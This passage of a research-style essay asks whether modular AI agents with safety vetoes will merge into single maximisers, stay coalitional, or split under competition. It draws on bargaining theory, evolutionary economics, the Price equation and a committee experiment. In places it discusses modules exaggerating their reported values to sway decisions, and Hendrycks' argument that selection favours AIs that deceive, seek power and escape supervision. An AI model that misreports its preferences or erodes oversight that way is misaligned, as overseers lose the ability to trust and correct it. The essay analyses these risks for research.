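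Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and the machine observes something to which one of them gave a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which become 0.75 and 0.25 when rescaled to add up to 1. After a second such observation, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Each observation triples the better predictor's odds, and after five the other party has a weight of about 0.4%. A part that gave up its veto can therefore lose nearly all its influence under terms it accepted.

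It accepts them because it expects to win. Suppose the only alternative to the first observation was an event to which the better predictor gave a probability of 0.1 and the other party 0.7. That event would have moved the weights to 0.125 and 0.875. Averaged over both possibilities, the weight each party expects by its own beliefs to have after one observation is about 0.69, up from 0.5. Neither therefore has a reason to refuse, although they can't both be right.

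The proof uses an imaginary coin toss. Heads stands for a world that works as Alice believes and where only her utility counts, and tails stands for the corresponding world for Bob. The merged machine acts like a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed and treats every observation as evidence of how it landed. Critch (2017) remarks in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a person who worked this way might feel that she was discovering the answer to a moral question.

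A safety module would be at a disadvantage under these terms because it guards against rare events. Suppose it puts the chance of a supplier causing an accident in any month at 5%, the cost module puts it at 1%, and the two merge with equal weights. Each month without an accident shifts a little weight to the cost module, which has a weight of 0.73 after two years without one. An accident would then raise the safety module's weight to about 0.65, but too late to prevent that accident.

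The safety module may not have been wrong either. If the risk is 5% a month, there is still a 29% chance of two years without an incident.

This drift depends on a lasting disagreement. Critch and Russell assume that each party knows what the other believes and has chosen not to change its own beliefs. If all of a purchasing agent's modules take their probabilities from one shared model of the world, their predictions will never differ, so their weights won't change. Critch and Russell also note that the parties must be willing to uphold the contract even after its bets are settled and one of them knows it has lost.

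### Ngo's case against merger

Richard Ngo, an independent AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in March 2025 that a weighted objective is too inflexible for parties that want their separate interests respected. In his version of the cake problem, Alice and Bob each value every extra slice as much as the last. An agent that maximises a weighted sum will give the whole cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, every division of the cake scores the same, so the smallest bribe could lead the agent to give Bob's share to Alice.

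Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose utility the agent will serve. But an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, so the pair would not be acting as a single maximiser when they chose to toss it. The loser would also have a strong reason to break the deal. They also can't tell the merged agent to value fairness between them, since its utility can contain only their two original utilities. Ngo considers this very risky for parties that can't foresee all the situations the agent will face.

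He also objects that merger gives each party a reason to lie. Suppose a purchase is worth +2 to the cost module and −3 to the safety module, and the merged agent adds up the values they report. If both report honestly, the total is −1 and the agent declines. If the cost module reports +4 instead, the total is +1 and the agent buys.

A veto rule does better here. When the modules consider a single proposal, exaggeration gets the cost module nowhere, because the safety module still refuses, and neither module gains by refusing a proposal that it likes. (Over a series of proposals, a module might refuse an acceptable one in the hope of a better one.)

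Ngo thinks that parties who cannot verify each other's honesty will bargain over a decision procedure that each does best by following. His model is the rule for sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. He suggests that an agent's parts could each have sole control of one type of decision, vote between two options, or let one part choose which other part decides. He calls agents built this way *coalitional*.

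The parts of a coalitional agent need not have vetoes, since voting and delegation both let the agent act over a part's objection. The closest thing to a veto on Ngo's list is giving one part sole charge of one type of decision, for example if the safety module alone decided whether a supplier's equipment was safe to install. His argument therefore supports the claim that the parts will stay distinct more strongly than the claim that they will keep their vetoes.

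Ngo's post drew several objections. One commenter argued that Alice would welcome a merger if she really valued every slice equally. Suppose she and Bob have $100 between them, and a coin toss will decide whose cakes cost $1 and whose cost $2. If they split the money, Alice gets 50 cakes or 25, an average of 37.5. If they merge into an agent that buys only the $1 cakes, she gets 100 cakes or none, an average of 50, and so does Bob. The same commenter pointed out that if each extra slice is worth less than the last, an agent maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities will usually divide the cake anyway, as it does with the utilities in Critch and Russell's example.

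Ngo agreed but replied that the deal fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Each party would want to misstate what its cakes cost, and whoever learned they would get no cakes would want to leave. Outsiders could also exploit the rule. If Bob's cakes cost $1, a friend of Alice's could offer Alice's cakes at 99 cents, and the whole joint budget would be spent on them.

Another commenter argued that two merging AI systems would not settle for a deal that both could improve on, so they would choose a merger on the Pareto frontier. The mergers on this frontier are exactly those that produce an expected-utility maximiser. If the frontier is flat at the point the systems want, as it is for John and David, they will toss coins to decide which maximiser to become. The commenter expects the frontier to be curved for agents with realistic preferences, which would make coin tosses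 unnecessary.

This seems right about ideal bargainers, but they don't face the difficulties that Ngo raises. Some deals on the frontier are available only to parties who know each other's utilities and keep their promises. Parties who might lie or renege have fewer deals to choose from, and the best of those could well be a vote or a division of responsibilities. Ngo has said he expects coalitional agents and ideal utility maximisers to converge in the limit of optimality. His claim concerns agents short of that limit, which in his view include agents far more capable than people.

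Another commenter thought Ngo's requirement of honesty was empty, because we can redescribe any procedure as one in which honest reports lead to the same results if we count each party's lies as part of the procedure. The requirement would then not distinguish coalitions from anything else, though it could still matter to an engineer choosing a procedure that works when modules exaggerate.

Ngo also drew on Scott Garrabrant, another AI safety researcher, who rejects the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers Boston to Atlanta should still prefer Boston as a fallback in case a plan to move to California fails. Garrabrant imagines a couple who would choose Boston because Bob's preference for it is stronger than Alice's for Atlanta. Bob then has an 80% chance of getting a job in California that would suit him very well. They agree to move to Atlanta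 if he doesn't get it, since the plan as a whole already favours him.

Philosophers have defended the independence axiom, for instance in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*. Some of Garrabrant's readers thought the couple could satisfy it by treating "Boston after losing the job" as a different outcome from "Boston". Even without that step, each of the couple's plans may maximise some weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that depend on everything that might have happened, including the job that Bob didn't get. If Garrabrant is right, a coalition that insists on this kind of fairness isn't being irrational, but we can't infer from this how well it would compete.

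### Whether a coalition would last

A coalition, like a merger, depends on promises being kept. Ngo raised the problem of keeping them in an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, which treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain over how the agent develops. Later versions of the agent would be under great pressure to break commitments that earlier, less capable versions had made, especially if those commitments turned out to be serious mistakes, and no outside authority would enforce them.

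Ngo suggests that an agent might keep its past promises anyway by reasoning from symmetry. If it breaks the promises of its past self, it has no reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. Since self-trust is valuable, many agents might settle on keeping their word. A simple part could then keep its influence long after the other parts had become much more intelligent, because it had secured that influence early. This would help a safety module that had fallen behind the rest of the agent. But Ngo calls the account speculative and presents the symmetry argument as unfinished.

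*Coalitional agency* also assumes that outside incentives are not the dominant influence on the agent's behaviour, although they can strengthen or weaken particular parts. This seriously limits how well the theory applies to competition, because it fits an agent with some slack better than one that will lose its customers if it is slow. Ngo also recognises that an organisation can become dysfunctional when many parties weigh in on every decision. He suggests drawing clear boundaries between the parts' responsibilities or reorganising the parts periodically, though parts may not trust a reorganisation imposed from above.

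A critic of Ngo's theory argued that a bargaining coalition is also unstable because its members could pick a leader at random and hand over control, which would make the agent an ordinary utility maximiser. The critic compared the parts of a highly optimised agent to the small organisms in a Portuguese man o' war, a colony so tightly integrated that it looks and acts like a single jellyfish.

Ngo answered that choosing a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier, though he conceded that coalitions have a kind of instability, like countries that fall into dictatorship. The strength of his answer depends on what the parts want. With Critch and Russell's utilities, a random leader who takes the whole cake gives Alice and Bob an expected 15 each, while an even split gives them 20. If every slice is worth the same, half a cake is also worth 15, so choosing a leader at random leaves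 them no worse off in expectation.

A coin toss can be the best available deal when no compromise is worth having. One of Garrabrant's readers recalled an older example with two AI systems, one that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants the same share turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, so an even division is worthless to both. A merged agent that added up their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other system would refuse to merge on those terms. Another reader proposed a coin toss that both systems trust, followed by building a new AI to serve the winner. A safety module with a fixed threshold might be in a similar position, since a contract that is half as safe as it requires may be useless to it.

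Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare two ways of combining agents. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities for outcomes, which stand for both what the agent predicts and what it favours. An agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, a choice they base on how neural networks are trained. *Linear pooling* averages the members' probabilities, which amounts to drawing a leader at random. *Logarithmic pooling* raises each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplies them across members, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

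Suppose two agents have the same favourite outcome but different second choices. Each assigns a probability of about 55% to the favourite, 45% to its own second choice and one in a million to the other's. On its own, each agent has an expected utility of about −0.69. Linear pooling with equal weights lowers this to about −3.62, because the other agent's second choice, which it considers dreadful, now happens more than a fifth of the time. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights gives the shared favourite a probability of 99.8% and raises each agent's expected utility to about −0.61.

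Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every member, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes, and for some groups no choice of weights works. A decision to approve or veto a proposal has only two outcomes, so in this model, modules that lean differently can't both gain by pooling their views on it. They might gain if the proposal could be amended.

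These proofs use a demanding baseline, in which each member compares the pooled result with what it would get if it controlled the outcome alone. A module that prefers sole control might still prefer pooling to a committee that can hardly act. The proofs' baseline is closer to the choice a part would face if it could leave.

### When the parts would rather separate

Critch argues that two parties that can't agree on how a shared machine should behave will by default obtain separate machines, which may then compete. He adds that they are more likely to give up on agreeing if the bargaining is difficult. For two countries, this could lead to an arms race in which both have less time to make their systems safe. Critch and Russell also give an everyday example, in which a team might share one office assistant or each member might have her own. If customers chose separate assistants, the market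 would in effect select the fork, even if no existing agent had split.

A party's *outside option* is what it can expect without a deal, and no party will knowingly accept less. Critch points out that a Pareto-optimal policy can leave a party below this level, so the parties must choose from the part of the Pareto frontier that beats both outside options. They also have a reason to exaggerate their outside options, because if Alice claims that she would do very well alone, Bob may concede her a higher weight.

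In an invented example, two parts of an agent earn a total of 12 minus a delay cost *d* if they keep their vetoes, and they share this equally. If they merge, they earn 14 together. If they separate, they earn 5 each. Separating is better than keeping the vetoes once *d* exceeds 2, because keeping them then earns the parts less than 10 in total. Merging earns the most at any delay cost, but to agree to it, each part must trust the terms and expect at least 5, or more than 5 if *d* is below 2.

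Suppose the merger terms promise 7 to each part, and a part that has given up its veto gets nothing if the terms are broken. If it thinks they will be kept with probability *q*, merger is worth 7*q* to it. When both parts have the same degree of trust, they will choose as follows:

| Delay cost *d* | Each part's share with vetoes | *q* = 0.6 (merger worth 4.2) | *q* = 0.75 (merger worth 5.25) | *q* = 0.9 (merger worth 6.3) |
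|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Keep vetoes | Keep vetoes | Merge |
| 1 | 5.5 | Keep vetoes | Keep vetoes | Merge |
| 3 | 4.5 | Split | Merge | Merge |

In this example, delay alone does not push the agent towards a single objective. When trust is low, raising *d*, the loss from delay, leads to a split, and both parts get less than the 7 they could have had. Once *d* is above 2, the parts merge only if *q* is at least 5/7, or about 71%. With no loss from delay, *q* must be at least about 86%, because the parts have more to lose by giving up their vetoes.

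Changing weights make trust harder to maintain. Suppose each part's share of the 14 is proportional to its weight, which simplifies Critch and Russell's theorem. When the worse predictor's weight falls to 0.25, its share falls to 3.5, and it would rather leave and earn 5. The parts could make the merger irrevocable, or they could agree that no weight may fall below 5/14, or about 36%. This floor would protect the weaker predictor but rule out some of the bets that made the merger attractive.

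Outside options are seldom equal. A safety module's is probably poor, because its value lies in stopping the other parts from doing harm and it may have little to do on its own. Suppose the cost module earns 8 alone, the safety module earns 2, and *d* is 1. With the vetoes in place, each gets 5.5. If the cost module can leave without permission, it can demand at least 8 of the 11 they earn together, leaving the safety module at most 3. In a merger, the cost module would again demand at least 8, leaving at most 6 of the 14 for the safety module.

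If the cost module also needs consent to leave, it can't credibly threaten to do so. A safety module therefore needs a veto over changes to the agent's structure more than over any particular purchase. To preserve the safety module's influence, a designer would have to prevent the other parts from taking the budget elsewhere.

*Coalitional agency* suggests another source of bargaining strength. A subagent that shares human goals could warn people that the other subagents do not share them. Being able to do this might give it influence even if it never issued a warning. For the purchasing agent, the safety module's outside option would then be to message the company's safety officer, who could shut the whole agent down.

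### Conditions that favour each outcome

Enforceable terms favour merger. When modules run inside one program, the developer can write their agreement into the code. Agents that belong to different companies would need contracts and courts, or some technical means of binding themselves. Where nothing enforces the terms, vetoes have an advantage, because a part that can still block a decision doesn't have to trust the others' promises. If delay then becomes too harmful, the parts are more likely to split than to merge.

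*Verifiable preferences* also favour merger, because they remove the incentive to exaggerate. The purchasing agent's modules could read each other's scoring rules if these were ordinary code. They would find it much harder to verify preferences spread through the parameters of a neural network. They would then have more reason to keep their vetoes or to adopt one of Ngo's procedures, which need less information about each part's preferences.

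*Divisible resources* make a fork easier. If the two parts in the example depended on a single data centre and could earn only 1 each apart, they would tolerate losses from delay of up to 10 before they preferred to split. That tolerance helps vetoes survive if the parts don't trust each other enough to merge. Parts that do trust each other can still merge, and a part that would earn little alone may have to accept worse terms once the vetoes cause large losses.

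Easy copying works in the opposite direction. A company that splits in two has to divide its staff, but two halves of an AI agent could each take a complete copy of the underlying model and divide only the budget and computing power. If this raised what each half earned alone from 5 to 5.8, they would prefer splitting to vetoes once *d* exceeded 0.4, and they would need about 83% confidence in the merger terms instead of 71%.

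In a coalition that votes, a part that could copy itself would gain votes, and the others would have to copy themselves in response or limit who may vote. Copying does not give a part more veto power, because two identical parts block the same proposals as one.

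## Models of competition and the unit it selects

An agent whose parts never bargain away their vetoes can still become rare if rival designs earn more and spread. Economists have argued since the 1950s about a similar question, whether markets leave only firms that maximise profit, even if no manager knows how to maximise it. A veto-based agent resembles a firm that doesn't maximise profit, because it turns down some gains that an agent with a weighted objective would take.

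### Survival as a stand-in for maximisation

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists need not assume that firms maximise anything. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible results, so a manager can't know which action will be most profitable. But firms that make a profit for whatever reason survive, and firms that make losses disappear. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, and an observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be, although none of the travellers planned it.

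This argument is weaker than it may look, because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors to make a profit, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if no one runs hard. Alchian added that how common a behaviour becomes depends on how well it does and how likely anyone is to try it. Veto-based purchasing agents could therefore remain standard for years if no vendor offers a good decisive alternative.

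Survival doesn't prove merit either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players have won equally often. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A vendor that had sold veto-based agents for ten years might also have survived by luck, and we couldn't judge this without knowing how many vendors had started.

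Milton Friedman drew a much stronger conclusion in 1953. *Special Issue Introduction*, which opened a 2017 journal issue on evolutionary theories of strategy, quotes his argument that businesses prosper and expand when their behaviour happens to match informed maximisation, while others lose resources and survive only if outsiders supply more. Economists may therefore treat firms "as if" they maximised. The equivalent claim about AI would be that successful agents will act as if they had a single utility function, whatever their internal structure. Friedman's exception for outside funding would apply too, since a product can keep its vetoes for as long as investors subsidise it.

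Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his doctoral thesis, using simple models of an evolving industry. Winter (2016) recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the conclusion depended on several key assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994) noted in *Optimisation and Evolution* that Winter's critique is much less well known than Friedman's essay.

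In *Innovation and Organization*, Tokumaru sets out Winter's main objections. Selection takes time, so it can favour some firms over others only if they follow fairly stable rules. But it acts on what firms do, and different rules can lead to the same action. In Winter's model, firms that don't maximise can survive alongside maximisers as long as their rules happen to produce the profit-maximising action under current conditions. Only a large and lasting change in conditions would remove them. Similarly, if a purchasing agent's modules rarely disagree about an offer, the agent will perform like its rival, and competition will have little effect on its vetoes.

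A less viable kind of firm can also dominate if enough new firms of that kind keep entering the industry. When successful firms grow, they change the prices that made them successful. Adding agents might do well while few of them compete for the same bargains, but less well once they have bid up the prices.

Tokumaru also describes a simulation by the economist Ulrich Witt in which profit-maximising firms were the most profitable but less likely to survive than firms that followed adaptive rules. The maximisers operated at almost exactly the best size for current demand, so they had no margin when demand changed unexpectedly.

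Another complication is that competition acts on a firm's performance as a whole. Winter pointed out that others may copy a successful firm's blunders along with its strengths. If the company with the best language model also happened to use vetoes, its rivals might copy both. They might also copy the lack of vetoes from a company that had succeeded for another reason.

### Which traders and firms a market keeps

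Later economists replaced these verbal arguments with theorems. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) surveys the results, which are most favourable to Friedman when markets are *complete*, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. If some traders in such a market have correct beliefs, all traders are equally patient, and total resources are bounded, then those with correct beliefs eventually hold all the wealth. This happens because traders give up claims on events they consider almost impossible in return for claims on events they think likely, so those who are right end up with the claims that pay.

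Critch and Russell's merged machine shifts weight towards the better predictor for much the same reason. Under the market theorem, accurate beliefs give a trader in these markets a competitive advantage, but her attitude to risk has no effect on whether she survives.

If markets are incomplete, traders with accurate beliefs can disappear. Suppose some investors are too optimistic about an asset and drive up its price. Better-informed investors may sensibly spend more now and save less. Their wealth then shrinks relative to that of the optimists, who keep reinvesting. In the same way, a decisive AI product with overconfident backers could outgrow a sounder one whose owners took their profits out.

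Blume and Easley also discuss traders who simply follow rules, whether or not those rules are rational. A trader whose rule always gives its share of total wealth the highest expected growth rate eventually owns everything. A trader with incomplete preferences could do this if its rule achieved that growth rate. The theorem gives no reason to expect that vetoes would help or hinder it in general.

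The results for firms are less favourable to Friedman. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. Only profit maximisers persist if the economy reaches a steady state, but it may never reach one. Prices depend on which firms hold the capital, so a firm's advantage can vanish as it grows, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had made a related criticism in 1957, arguing that if selection is our reason for believing in maximisation, we should model the selection instead of assuming its result.

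### When one bad action is ruinous

The growth-rate result matters for vetoes because average profit is a poor guide to growth when losses compound. Suppose a decisive agent increases its owner's capital by 10% in 95% of months and loses 80% of it in the other 5%. A veto-based agent avoids the disasters but misses many good deals, so it gains 3% every month. The decisive agent has the higher average return, 5.5% a month. But in a typical ten years it has six disasters, which leave its owner with about 3.3 times the original capital, while the veto-based agent's owner has about 35 times.

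According to Blume and Easley, the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found that the decision rules that maximise a firm's expected profit are not the ones that give it the best chance of long-run survival. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a run of losses will eventually exceed the reserve.

*Fruit of Preterition*, an essay written under Richard Ngo's mentorship, gives a more extreme example. A tribe can live in gardens, where it multiplies tenfold in 99% of generations and dies out in the other 1%, or on a heath, where it always multiplies by 1.1. Expected growth per generation is nine times as high in the gardens, but a tribe that stays there has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations and almost no chance of lasting 1,000.

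This example favours caution because the whole tribe lives or dies together. If each family faced its own 1% risk, the gardens would lose one family in a hundred each generation and still grow far faster than the heath. Likewise, if 5% of the decisive agent's customers lost 80% of their capital in any month while the rest gained 10%, their total capital would grow by about 5.5% a month, compared with 3% under the veto-based agent.

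Whether competition rewards caution in AI agents therefore depends partly on whether their failures coincide. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, and even different models tend to make the same mistakes, so a single flaw could affect many customers at once. Such shared failures favour vetoes more than Sah and Stiglitz's arithmetic does, because their ratio of expected losses to expected gains leaves out compounding. But competition rewards a veto only if it stops the ruinous action. The agent's owner must also be the one who would bear the loss, because a disaster that hurts only outsiders won't slow the product's growth.

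Judging agents over short periods also favors the less cautious one. In the example with monthly returns, the decisive agent has a 54% chance of avoiding a disaster in its first year. If it does, its owner will have 3.1 times the original capital, compared with 1.4 times for the veto-based agent's owner. Customers and investors choosing between the two products after a year would probably choose the decisive agent, even though it does worse over ten years.

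*Fruit of Preterition* describes one way that caution might survive this early period. In small populations, chance outweighs small differences in success. As a rough rule, selection acts on an advantage or disadvantage *s* only if *s* multiplied by the effective population size is at least 1. Suppose that lost deals put an agent with a veto at a 2% disadvantage each round, but agents without one eventually suffer an average disadvantage of 10% from disasters. With between 10 and 50 competitors, selection would act on the 10% disadvantage but not the 2% one. The essay presents this derivation as very heuristic, and developers who test each version thousands of times could notice a 2% disadvantage however few competitors they had.

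### Companies that fail and companies that change

The models so far mostly treat a firm's behaviour as fixed. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that the core features of organisations, such as their stated goals, form of authority and main technology, are nearly fixed. On their view, populations of organisations change mainly because some organisations fail and others replace them.

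In the 1984 version of their theory, competition produces this rigidity by favouring organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Both depend on routines that stay much the same from day to day. An organisation that rebuilds its core becomes less reliable and, for a while, is more likely to fail.

Selection by replacement can be slow. *Special Issue Introduction* describes simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competition among organisations took a very long time to approach a steady state. Weaker strategies that became established early were often never displaced. The article also cites William Barnett's finding that large organisations can be weak competitors and still survive because institutional advantages protect them. A veto-based design that big vendors adopted early might last for either reason.

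An AI developer whose product is losing to competitors can usually redesign it. If 10% of the developers selling veto-based agents failed each year and none changed its design, 73% would still be selling such agents after three years. If none failed but half of those still using vetoes dropped them each year, only 12.5% would be. Most developers would have dropped vetoes in the second case without any company failing, so a count of failed companies would greatly underestimate the pressure against vetoes.

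Hannan and Freeman's theory fits better when the veto is part of the company's identity. A vendor will find a veto much harder to remove if its contracts promise an independent safety module and it has hired staff and won customers on that basis. Changing quickly also has drawbacks. *Special Issue Introduction* summarises a study in which Elizabeth Pontikes and Barnett found that organisations needed a consistent commitment to a field of knowledge before they could use that knowledge well in the market. Those that entered the field only after it had proved valuable gained less from it.

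Developers' ability to redesign their products is also central to a dispute about natural selection among AIs. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet the conditions for evolution, since they vary, developers copy them, and some variants spread more than others. He expected competition to push companies and armed forces to give these systems more work and less supervision. Systems that deceive people or seek power would often have an advantage, and the most influential AIs could end up promoting their own spread at humanity's expense. His proposed remedies include constraints on what AIs may do. A veto is such a constraint, so his argument implies that competition would tend to remove it unless something protected it.

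The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development looks more like domesticating animals than evolution in the wild. People with foresight choose which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

Their reply is a good objection to the claim that competition must make AIs selfish, but it gives little reason to expect vetoes to last. Someone who breeds dogs for obedience will not keep those that refuse commands. Customers who choose AI agents for obedience may likewise reject an agent whose safety module blocks their instructions, unless they have come to value being stopped.

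### Selection within and between companies

Competition inside a company can work against a design while competition between companies works in its favour. An equation published by the geneticist George Price in the early 1970s separates the two effects. Suppose each agent either has vetoes or is decisive, and its copies are always of the same kind. The two-level form of the equation is then

w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

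Here z is 1 for a veto-based agent and 0 for a decisive one, so its average z̄ is the share of all agents that are veto-based, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one round. For each agent, w is the number of agents it becomes in the round, counting itself, and w̄ is the average of w over all agents. W and Z are the averages of w and z within one company.

The first term on the right is the covariance across companies between the share of veto-based agents and growth rate. It is positive if companies with a larger share of veto-based agents grow faster. The second term is the covariance within each company between having vetoes and multiplying, averaged over companies in proportion to their size. It is negative if decisive agents multiply faster than veto-based agents in the same company.

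In an invented example, developers A and B each run 100 agents. A has 80 veto-based agents and B has 20. In each company, decisive agents multiply by 1.2 while veto-based agents only maintain their numbers. But customers trust A more, so all of A's agents multiply by a further 1.5 or, in a second version, 1.3:

| | A: veto-based | A: decisive | B: veto-based | B: decisive | Overall veto-based share |
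|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 50% |
| After one round, trust factor 1.5 | 120 | 36 | 20 | 96 | 51.5% |
| After one round, trust factor 1.3 | 104 | 31.2 | 20 | 96 | 49.4% |

With a trust factor of 1.5, the veto-based share falls from 80% to 77% inside A and from 20% to 17% inside B, but it rises overall because A grows much more than B. In the equation, the term between companies is 0.06 and the term within them is −0.04. Dividing their sum, 0.02, by the average growth of 1.36 gives a rise of about 1.5 percentage points. With a trust factor of 1.3, the two terms are 0.0288 and −0.0368, so the overall share falls. The overall share stays the same when the trust factor is about 1.36.

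If the same growth rates continue with a trust factor of 1.5, the overall share of agents with vetoes peaks at 53.2% after three rounds, drops below half in the seventh and is about 38% after ten. It falls because decisive agents keep gaining ground inside A, so A's growth eventually adds mostly decisive agents. The assumption that customers keep trusting A as much as before is also generous, since only 53% of its agents have vetoes after seven rounds.

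If each company instead restores its original mix after every round, the within-company term has no lasting effect, and the overall share climbs to 77% after ten rounds as A outgrows B. A company rule that fixes the proportion of veto-based agents can therefore matter more than a somewhat larger trust factor.

If agents can be redesigned, the equation needs another term for those that change kind. After the first round with a trust factor of 1.5, A has 120 veto-based agents. If its engineers removed the vetoes from four of them, the overall share of veto-based agents would return to 50%, so a small amount of adaptation can cancel the effect of selection between companies.

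Price's equation is an accounting identity, so we can't use it to explain why A grew faster. If A grew faster because its agents were cheaper, the term between companies would be just as large, and vetoes would be spreading for reasons unrelated to customers' trust.

### How a group becomes a unit of selection

The same conflict between levels can arise inside a single agent, where the competitors are its parts. *Fruit of Preterition* calls its account of how parts become bound together "coalitional Darwinism". The account starts with organisms that live in separate patches and can cooperate with or exploit each other. Exploiters do better within each patch, but patches of cooperators do better than patches of exploiters.

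A patch can become a unit of selection only if its members keep out exploiters from elsewhere, police those that arise inside, and suppress competition among themselves. Once they also reproduce together, selection acts on the patch as a whole, and its members become something like its genes.

AI agents already satisfy part of this account, because a developer normally copies all of an agent's modules together. But engineers can also replace modules one at a time. If a safety module slows down an otherwise successful purchasing agent, they can remove it while the rest of the agent spreads, so competition may act on the module as well as on the agent. Binding the modules together would require something that stops developers from replacing one alone, such as a certificate that covers only the complete product.

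*Fruit of Preterition* also estimates how much selfishness competition would tolerate in the parts. Suppose that a subagent gains an advantage *s* by a selfish act that does *r* times as much damage to the whole agent. The act can spread and persist if

1/N(subagents) ≤ s ≤ 1/(r · N(agents))

where the two N's are the effective numbers of competing subagents and competing agents. Below the lower limit, the gain is too small for selection among subagents to detect. Above the upper limit, the damage is large enough for selection among agents to remove the agent.

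The essay suggests that *r* is about 1 in a veto system, because any one part can obstruct the whole, and about 1 divided by the number of subagents in a parliament whose members have equal power. With 100 subagents and 20 agents, selfish gains between 1% and 5% could persist in a veto system, while gains of up to 500% could persist in a parliament. Competition between agents would thus act much sooner against a part that abuses a veto than against one that abuses a vote. This doesn't show that competition would eliminate the veto, because the agent could respond by policing its parts more closely.

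These limits also suggest that the level of selection affects how small a disadvantage can be and still matter. With ten rival companies, chance would outweigh any disadvantage smaller than about 10% per round. With 10,000 variants competing inside a training process, a disadvantage of 0.01% could be enough. A veto that carries a slight disadvantage might therefore survive competition between companies but be selected against during training. The essay supports this idea only weakly, since it claims only that such effects can exist in principle and leaves most of the mathematics for neural networks to later work.

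### Selection inside training

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes a research programme on selection theorems, which are results about the kinds of agent that a selection process, such as natural selection, machine learning or the pursuit of profit, would favour in a broad class of environments. A selection theorem might concern the form of an agent's goals, the information those goals depend on, or how they are built into a physical system. One of the paper's examples is the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximising the long-run growth of a gambler's money.

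*Why Subagents?*, by John Wentworth, seems to predict that competition favours committees, or at least does not eliminate them. His later argument with Lorell reversed that prediction by comparing the original committee with a better rival that could sign contracts.

The reversal shows a weakness in the programme's predictions. As Wentworth acknowledges, many of these theorems do not involve selection. They show that one strategy dominates another, and he infers that the better one would win, all else equal. Winter's objections apply to that inference, which holds only if the better strategy appears, its advantage affects what the agent does, and conditions stay stable long enough for the difference to matter.

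A sympathetic reviewer of the essay expects selection theorems to be most useful for describing the limit of very strong optimisation, but doubts that the best-known ones describe real agents well. Real training resembles the race among Alchian's runners because it compares a network with the variants it can easily reach, not with an ideal agent.

Training might also create subagents that nobody designed. Kidd (2022), in *Selection processes for subagents*, lists five ways this could happen:

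- An agent may have to act quickly on information that arrives late. An animal that can't yet tell how fast a predator is might plan both to fight and to flee, using separate circuits, and choose once it knows.
- Several small circuits, each pursuing a simple goal, may be easier for training to find than one large circuit that captures a complex goal.
- A system that has to predict groups of people may build internal models of each person, and those models may start to influence its own choices.
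- If some demands are constant and others come and go, separate subsystems may be easier to learn, and damage to one of them will do less harm to the others.
- Internal opponents may improve performance, as when one part of a system criticises what another part produces.

Kidd describes these as rough thoughts and doesn't consider it settled that the human brain has subagents. If these processes occur, they favour agents with parts, but most of them give no reason for those parts to have vetoes. In the predator example, a final step selects one plan and ignores the other. The small circuits in the second process need something to switch between them, and Kidd suggests a global overseer. An internal critic comes closest to a veto, although its objection might only lower a plan's score.

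Training, like the markets Alchian described, rewards results regardless of how an agent reaches them. Suppose one network contains a part that can block actions and another weighs the same concerns in a single score. If they produce the same outputs on every training task, they earn the same reward, so the reward can't select between them. They might still behave differently on an unfamiliar task later, but that training could no longer select between them. The reward could select for or against a veto only if training included cases where the veto changed the result.

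Kidd suggests an experiment for the first of his processes. Researchers would train a network on a game in which the best policy depends heavily on a random variable, and reveal that variable only to the last layer. If the pressure towards subagents is strong, the earlier layers should work out several policies separately, and the last layer should choose between them. To test for vetoes, the researchers would also need to check whether any part could block a choice the others favoured.

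## Experiments with model committees and with models that change

A developer can measure the effect of a veto by building one committee and changing only its decision rule. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), at the Spanish bank Santander, did this in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* with six modules, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4. Each module judged proposals by its own standard: novelty, complete proofs, simplicity, resistance to attack, sound proof methods or low running costs. The purchasing agent's modules also look for different things.

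The modules reviewed six designs for Byzantine consensus, a way for a network of computers to agree even if some of them (fewer than a third) fail or lie. All six designs had already met hard constraints on fault tolerance, message traffic, proofs and length of explanation. The committee then applied four rules to them:

| Decision rule | Designs accepted, out of six |
|---|---|
| Hard veto: every module must accept | 0 |
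| Rule negotiated by the modules | 2 |
| The negotiated rule after one approved change | 3 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 |

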